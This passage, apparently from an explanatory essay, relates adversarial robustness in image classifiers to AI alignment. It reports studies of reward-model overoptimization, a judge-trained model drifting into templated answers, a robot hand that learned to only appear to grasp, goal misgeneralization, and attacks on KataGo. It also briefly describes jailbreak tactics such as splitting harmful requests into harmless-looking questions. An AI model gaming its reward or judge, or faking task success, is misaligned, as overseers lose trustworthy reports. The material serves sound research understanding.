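| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the network they were built for but almost no others. The network trained on them learned what a person would have learned, and labelled 75.9% of the test pictures as the next class.

Nakkiran also made a task in which no faint pattern predicts anything. Each picture is all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test picture after changes of 0.01. Overfitting caused this vulnerability, since the network was robust when training was stopped early.

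Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule out such errors. They claim that repairing them will not be enough, because the useful non-robust features will remain. They add that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool other networks. Nakkiran agrees that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and that standard attacks find the kind based on features.

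The exchange did not settle how much each contributes to an ordinary network's mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on their next-class pictures follow the non-robust features more than the visible content. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with standard attacks, the results were mixed. With 2-norm changes, the network gave the correct label more often than the next-class label, 33.2% to 27.3%. With infinity-norm changes, it gave the next-class label more often, 40.4% to 23.7%.

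Nakkiran also calls the formal definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that this can happen when a useless, easily changed pattern is added to a robust feature, since the combination counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede the point about the definition, but reply that such mixtures can't explain their results. An attack would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on pictures altered towards the next class, and labelled as that class, would connect the useful part with the wrong label and do badly on the test.

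### A demand from outside the data

If a faint pattern really predicts "deer", nothing in the pictures and labels indicates that a network should ignore it. The network should ignore it because people do, and someone has to add that requirement. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that such patterns are non-robust only "under a human-selected notion of similarity", and that robust models will need human assumptions built into their training.

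"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" analyses a simple task in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The most accurate classifier for such data has its own measure of distance, under which a tiny change counts as large if it is in a direction that reliably separates the classes. The attacker's changes are measured by the 2-norm, which treats all directions alike. The classifier is vulnerable because the two distances differ, and adversarial training gives it a distance that is a mixture of both.

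Correct labels do not prevent the problem. Nakkiran points out that the next-class experiment implies a way to sabotage training. Someone could add the faint patterns of dogs to every picture of a deer and keep the label "deer". People would find nothing wrong with the training set, but a network trained on it would learn to call many dogs "deer". Nakkiran estimates that doing this to every class would make the network mislabel images this way 43.7% of the time.

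Training on more pictures of the same kind doesn't seem to supply the missing requirement either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures and found that gains in robustness levelled off. Even the best models failed on altered pictures that people handled easily.

A norm ball captures part of the human standard. It discourages a network from using patterns that small changes can reverse, but not from using overly robust features, which people also ignore.

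### What the demand changes in a network

Adversarial training has the unintended side effect of making a network's gradients easier for people to recognise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss as an image to show which pixels most affect a network's answer. The gradient looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other features that people would point to for adversarially trained ones. When the researchers allowed large changes, attacks on the robust networks often produced images that looked like the other class, which fits what Gaziv and colleagues later found with human participants.

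Tsipras and colleagues judged this by looking at the pictures and call their experiments exploratory, but others found the same link. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, 2019) found it in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, a different method that relies on random noise. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2022) tested the link in the other direction. They trained networks to have gradients that make sense to people, and the networks became significantly more robust.

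The cost is accuracy on ordinary pictures, 4.4 percentage points in the first table above. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise accuracy when there are few training pictures, especially on MNIST, but lowers it when there are many. They also prove that for some data the loss is unavoidable. Like the task that Tramèr and Boneh analysed, theirs has one strong number, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak ones that are nearly always right when added up but that an attacker can reverse with small changes. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate without an attack:

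1. The strong number is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier is wrong on at most 1%. On at least four fifths of the inputs where the strong number is wrong, the classifier must therefore side with the weak numbers.
2. Now take an input whose strong number is right, and let the attacker reverse the weak ones. It looks just like an input from the other class whose strong number is wrong.
3. The classifier again sides with the weak numbers at least four fifths of the time, so it is right at most one fifth of the time.
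4. Such inputs make up 95% of the total, which limits robust accuracy to 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. The remaining 5% cannot raise this limit.

A classifier that settles for 95% accuracy can have 95% robust accuracy too, by using only the strong number.

One objection is that people are both accurate and robust, so real pictures can't be like this. Tsipras and colleagues answer that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. The class distances that Yang and colleagues measured support the objection for the standard datasets, but training may not find a classifier that is both accurate and robust even if one exists. A network that relies on brittle patterns loses accuracy when it can no longer use them, unless it learns equally useful patterns to replace them.

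The human-like effects also have limits. Adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only near its training pictures. Reznik and colleagues suggest this may explain why robust models classified the study's generated pictures so differently from people. Even when participants said they were certain, the four models used to make the pictures agreed with them only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

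### Training on human comparisons

A more direct way to add the human standard is to train on people's judgements of similarity. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used a test in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish, but many vision models pick the cat. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) attributes the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

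The THINGS collection has millions of these choices but only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a large model without making it lose other skills. The researchers therefore fitted a small add-on to one model so that it imitated the human choices. They then ran that model on sets of three drawn from a million other pictures, and trained more models on its choices.

On new sets of three that mixed broadly different categories, one classifier's agreement with the majority human choice rose from 36.1% to 65.7%, where guessing would give about 33%. The models also improved on ordinary tasks. They were more accurate at recognising a category from a single example in 32 of 40 tests, and they performed better when test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy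 rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Muttenthaler and colleagues describe these gains as greater robustness, but the photographs in these tests had no deliberately chosen perturbations, so the gains are not evidence that the models can resist an attacker. DreamSim was trained on human comparisons and was still easy to fool with tiny changes. A likely reason is that people in such studies compare visibly different pictures. Training on their choices can teach a model that a fox belongs with a cat, but it never directly penalises the model for reacting to a faint pattern added to the fox. Adversarial training does seem to bring models closer to human similarity judgements. Croce and colleagues found this for both CLIP and DINO, another family of image models.

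Across existing models, resemblance to human vision predicts robustness poorly. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks and attacked them at three budgets of up to 1/255. Larger attacks would have erased the differences between models. A model's average similarity to recorded brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no significant relationship at the other two. A few individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, including some that measure whether a model recognises objects by shape when shape and texture conflict.

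## What this teaches about specifying intended behaviour

Labelled photographs don't determine which patterns a network should ignore, so researchers have to specify that themselves. People who build more general AI systems have a similar problem. They want a system to do what they intend, but they can train it only on what they have written down or measured. The field of *AI alignment* works on this problem.

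### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three meanings of "specification". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, restate them as three kinds of objective:

- **Ideal:** the good behaviour that the designers have in mind.
- **Design:** the objective that they actually use to build the system.
- **Revealed:** the objective that best describes what the system does.

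Shah and colleagues illustrate their argument with simulated agents and language models. Extending the distinction to norm balls is an inference, but it fits well:

| Specification | In image robustness | How it departs from the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Give every picture the label that people would give it | – |
| Design | Give every picture in the norm ball the original picture's label | Some pictures in the ball have a new human label, and many harmless changes lie outside it |
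| Revealed | Whatever the trained classifier does | The classifier still gets some pictures in the ball wrong |

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses *misspecification* for a designer's mistake that makes the design differ from the ideal. Even when the design is correct, the system's behaviour can depart from it. Shah and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization* as a system competently pursuing an unintended goal that fits its training.

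Researchers gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, each with two unknown values to request before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted the rule "ask at least one question" as well as the intended rule, "ask for whatever you don't know". In another test, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

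The overly robust features that Tramèr and colleagues described are a similar case, because testing a network on ordinary MNIST digits seldom shows whether it relies on them. More varied training examples brought one of Shah and colleagues' agents close to the intended behaviour, but only partly fixed the MNIST networks.

Making a network follow its design specification does not make that specification match what people intended. The certified MNIST network followed its specification almost perfectly, and for that reason disagreed with people about many of the redrawn digits.

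### Pursuing a proxy too far

A norm ball is an imperfect proxy for what people perceive as the same input, because it excludes some inputs they would see as the same and includes some they would see as different. The general warning about proxies is *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Researchers have measured this effect in language models. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two replies people will prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far such optimisation can go before it does harm. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies. They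 then optimised replies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The simplest method is to generate *n* replies and keep the one with the highest proxy score. This moves the distribution of replies away from what the language model would ordinarily produce. The usual measure of that movement is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for this method is about ln *n* − 1 when *n* is large. If *d* is its square root, the change in the gold score closely followed

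*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α describes how fast the replies improve at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors overtake the improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score rises until *d* reaches 2.5, which takes about 1,400 replies, and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall.

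Simple random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves of equal width. A reply that scores two points above average would then be about one point above average in true quality, so optimising the proxy would still raise quality, but by half as much as the score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer improves them.

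Gao and colleagues call adversarial robustness a closely related field, but the detailed comparison with norm balls is an inference, and it is inexact. They optimised harder against a fixed proxy, whereas a larger norm budget changes the proxy itself. Optimisation against a reward model also exposes mainly one kind of error, because it favours replies that the proxy overrates. When the proxy underrates good replies, the language model stops producing them, and the loss is easy to miss.

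Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that scores every reply too high by the same amount. It still ranks the replies correctly, so choosing the top-scoring one does no harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that got worse almost from the start of training. On 84 test questions, its accuracy was 50% after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. Over all of training, its accuracy on a set of 320 questions fell by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew 86 words longer and gained citations and legal jargon.

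More human feedback makes a proxy safer to optimise, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the average improvement in a simplified model:

σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the permitted divergence, *M* the number of comparisons between replies, *p* the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt, and σ the spread in their quality. The part with *M* comes from counting replies, since *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* of them, and about 2*pM* of those suit the prompt. At best, the comparisons let a model pick the best suitable reply, and the best of *N* random draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 ln *N*) above average. Raising *pM* from a thousand to a million raises this limit by only 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted pattern explained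 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

How much this matters depends on what the system can do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most published examples of systems exploiting their objectives were harmless and designers could usually correct the objective. But they prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe. In their analysis, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Image classifiers provide no evidence either way, because a wrong label has no effect until someone acts on it.

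### Judges that a model learns to satisfy

A developer can also have an existing language model judge each reply against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard questions. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, which was too expensive to use throughout training.

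At first both scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rose. Yang and colleagues concede that a bias that changed during training could have this effect, so they also examined the answers and found that they had become more like templates.

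Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always earns a reward. With about half the criteria left out, the average score from the stronger judge late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The method only reduces the problem, since the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

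Researchers who fooled perceptual distances such as DreamSim deliberately searched for errors in those measures. In the work by Yang and colleagues, ordinary training exposed the judge's errors without an attacker.

A learned judge can also make a defence look better than it is. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that filters a model's output with a classifier similar to the judge used in the test. This defence can score almost perfectly by blocking whatever the judge would count as harmful, even if the filter and the judge miss the same harmful replies.

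### When checking is easier than doing

Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure that always groups inputs by their human labels would already solve the classification task. By analogy, a complete statement of how an AI system should behave might be as hard to produce as a system that behaves that way. Nobody has proved this about behaviour in general, and there are two reasons to hope that the difficulty matters less in practice.

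A specification can rule out a few dangerous actions and leave the rest open, but even a ban that is short to write may be hard to define and test. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that such partial specifications make language models easier to secure than image classifiers. On this view, a classifier must label guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context. They reply that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

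Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors by multiplying them. Shah and colleagues describe *debate*, in which two AI systems earn rewards for convincingly showing flaws in each other's behaviour. A person can then judge a specific objection without having to find it.

Image labels show a limit to this hope. A program that could reliably check whether a label was right for any picture of a digit could also classify digits, by trying all ten labels and keeping the one that passed. The same is true of any task with only a few possible answers. The hope is more reasonable for mathematical proofs or long programs, which have far too many possible answers to try.

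Checking also relies on people noticing mistakes. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues cite, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The feedback recorded what people thought they saw. Gao and colleagues point out that their own measurements leave out this kind of error, because they compared a proxy with its labels and not the labels with what people wanted. Rando and colleagues add that people without expertise struggle to judge whether instructions for a bomb would work.

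Errors of this kind have no close counterpart in image classification. When Gaziv and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and people saw a frog, it was reasonable to call "frog" the correct label. But whether a hand has grasped the ball does not depend on what people see, so people who approve a failed grasp are mistaken.

### Losing at a game with exact rules

In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture stones by surrounding them. The game has an exact standard of success because its rules determine who has won. If poor specifications were the only cause of brittle behaviour, a Go program far stronger than any person should be hard to beat.

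In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by playing against itself. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters.

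Their first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the attacker. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new attacker. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without lookahead, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players.

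The attacking programs lost at Go even to amateurs. Human experts learned to copy the ring attack and beat several superhuman programs with it, so the attack did not depend on a computer's precision.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to repair the weakness. They tested three defences, each against attackers newly trained to beat it. The table shows how often the attacker won when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move:

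| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions with rings, as KataGo's developer did until May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | 42% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer | 78% |

The program from the nine rounds did beat almost every attack it had trained on, and new attackers had more trouble against it when it searched deeply. But most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the same ring. A person who has learned the idea once can recognise it in other shapes, but the programs had to learn each version separately, much as image classifiers had to train on rotations to withstand them.

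The cause remains uncertain. The transformer result rules out one type of network as the explanation, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only itself may never explore certain positions. Whether that is a flaw in the specification depends on how broadly the term is defined. *Alignment of Language Agents* counts the training environment and learning method as part of the specification, which would include self-play. If the specification is only the goal, KataGo had the right goal but failed to learn behaviour that achieves it against unusual opponents.

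Even in Go, "robust" had to be defined, and Tseng and colleagues used three definitions: a program should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid, training an opponent that beats it should take a lot of compute, and more thinking time should help it overcome its weaknesses. The first definition makes human play part of the standard, even for a program that plays much better than people do. The researchers conclude that if programs are this hard to defend in such a narrow game, defending them in more open-ended tasks will probably be harder.

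### Language models without a norm ball

For language models, it is harder even to define a successful attack. Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr from the image studies, regard the norm-ball problem as artificial but well defined. They call robustness within the ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. This claim is mostly right for photographs, except for the invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found within the usual perturbation limit.

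A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards should block. Image researchers need to limit how much an attacker can change a picture because the correct answer depends on the picture, and replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A harmful reply is wrong whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreak can be any text and doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt. Counting every prompt that produces harmful text is too broad, though, because a model that repeats a harmful sentence on request reveals no new weakness.

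Rando and colleagues describe further difficulties:

- **No formal definition of harm:** Many automated judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless.
- **No good way to search:** Words can't change gradually as pixel values do, which makes automated searches inefficient. Many of these searches only look for prompts that make an agreeable opening such as "Sure" more likely. Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger attacks by hand than automated methods did.
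- **Stronger attackers:** Some studies let the attacker retrain the model. For an image classifier, that would make the problem trivial.
- **Changing targets:** Companies often update their models without announcing it, so researchers can't be sure that two tests used the same system.

The field has arguably turned to real threats, and Rando and colleagues accept that models may be improving against typical attacks, but they see little progress in the worst case. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they want researchers to state their aim. They recommend realistic attacks for security and narrow, formal problems for scientific understanding.

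### Proofs, preferences and principles

Researchers disagree about what kind of specification to give more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues for a mathematical one, with the aim of a quantitative guarantee of safety. Its approach combines a *world model* that describes how the AI system affects the world, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that checks the system against both.

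A certified image classifier is a small example of this approach. Its world model is a set of pixel changes, its specification is "the label stays the same", and its proof is only as good as that model and specification. The approach has one advantage over the norm ball, because a safety specification only has to exclude unacceptable effects, not reproduce human judgement in full. Limits on a reactor's temperature are probably much easier to specify than limits on harmful advice.

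Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models while attacks and harms lack formal definitions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more broadly that optimising any fixed formal statement of values is not enough for robust alignment once systems become more capable and autonomous and encounter new conditions. It accepts fixed specifications for AI systems that serve as tools, and mainly objects to specifications that cannot change in response to the system they govern. That objection would be weaker against a proof that people redo whenever the specification changes.

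Learning from human preferences avoids having to write the standard down, since people only need to choose between examples, but it produces a proxy that the system can exploit. Fresh feedback during training helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total movement *d* into *k* rounds of reinforcement learning, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. Ten rounds therefore add only about twice as much as three. The Go program that still lost after nine rounds of training is another reason not to rely on repetition.

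A third approach is to write principles in ordinary language and train the model to apply them with judgement. OpenAI's main document of this kind is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour, although it is written in prose, not mathematics. The company revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

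OpenAI's revised Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also tells models how to use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, and drops much of the earlier guidance on style. Anthropic also guides its models with written principles, which it calls a constitution.

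Principles can apply to situations that nobody listed in advance, which lists of image transformations failed to cover. But principles need an interpreter, which during training is often another model. There is also no agreed test, comparable to robust accuracy, of whether a model follows them. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, according to a Reuters story relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

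The examples matter as much as the principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the examples added to the new version have answers that several considerations already support. Such examples don't show how to decide difficult cases. The training data for DreamSim had a similar limitation, because Fu and colleagues had removed every comparison on which people disagreed.

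### Conduct without agreed labels

The analogy with images is weakest where people disagree about what is right. People agree about nearly every unaltered digit, so researchers could take the human label as the correct answer and argue about how to approximate it. Much of what AI systems do has no agreed answer that researchers could use in the same way.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks what an AI system should be aligned with. It considers instructions and intentions, among other possibilities, and argues that even following people's expressed intentions may sometimes be inadequate. Suppose someone who has just had an argument asks an assistant to write a cruel letter to a friend. The instruction is to be cruel, the intention may be to show how much the argument hurt, and by the next morning the person may wish they had never sent the letter. The friend's interests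 matter too. A survey could show what most people would want the assistant to do, but majority opinion does not settle a moral question the way it settles whether a picture looks like a 3.

OpenAI's Model Spec deals with part of this through a *chain of command*, which ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The model can use this ranking to resolve conflicting instructions, but not to judge whether the higher-ranked instruction is a good one.

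The difference between judging pictures and judging conduct is a matter of degree. People disagree about some pictures, such as shapes between a 3 and a 7, and agree about some conduct. Hardly anyone, for example, wants an assistant to report that it has finished a task it never started. The image results carry over best to cases like that, where the standard is clear but hard to measure. When people disagree about a picture's label, researchers can discard the picture, but an assistant that receives a disputed request has to respond, even if only by asking a question or refusing.
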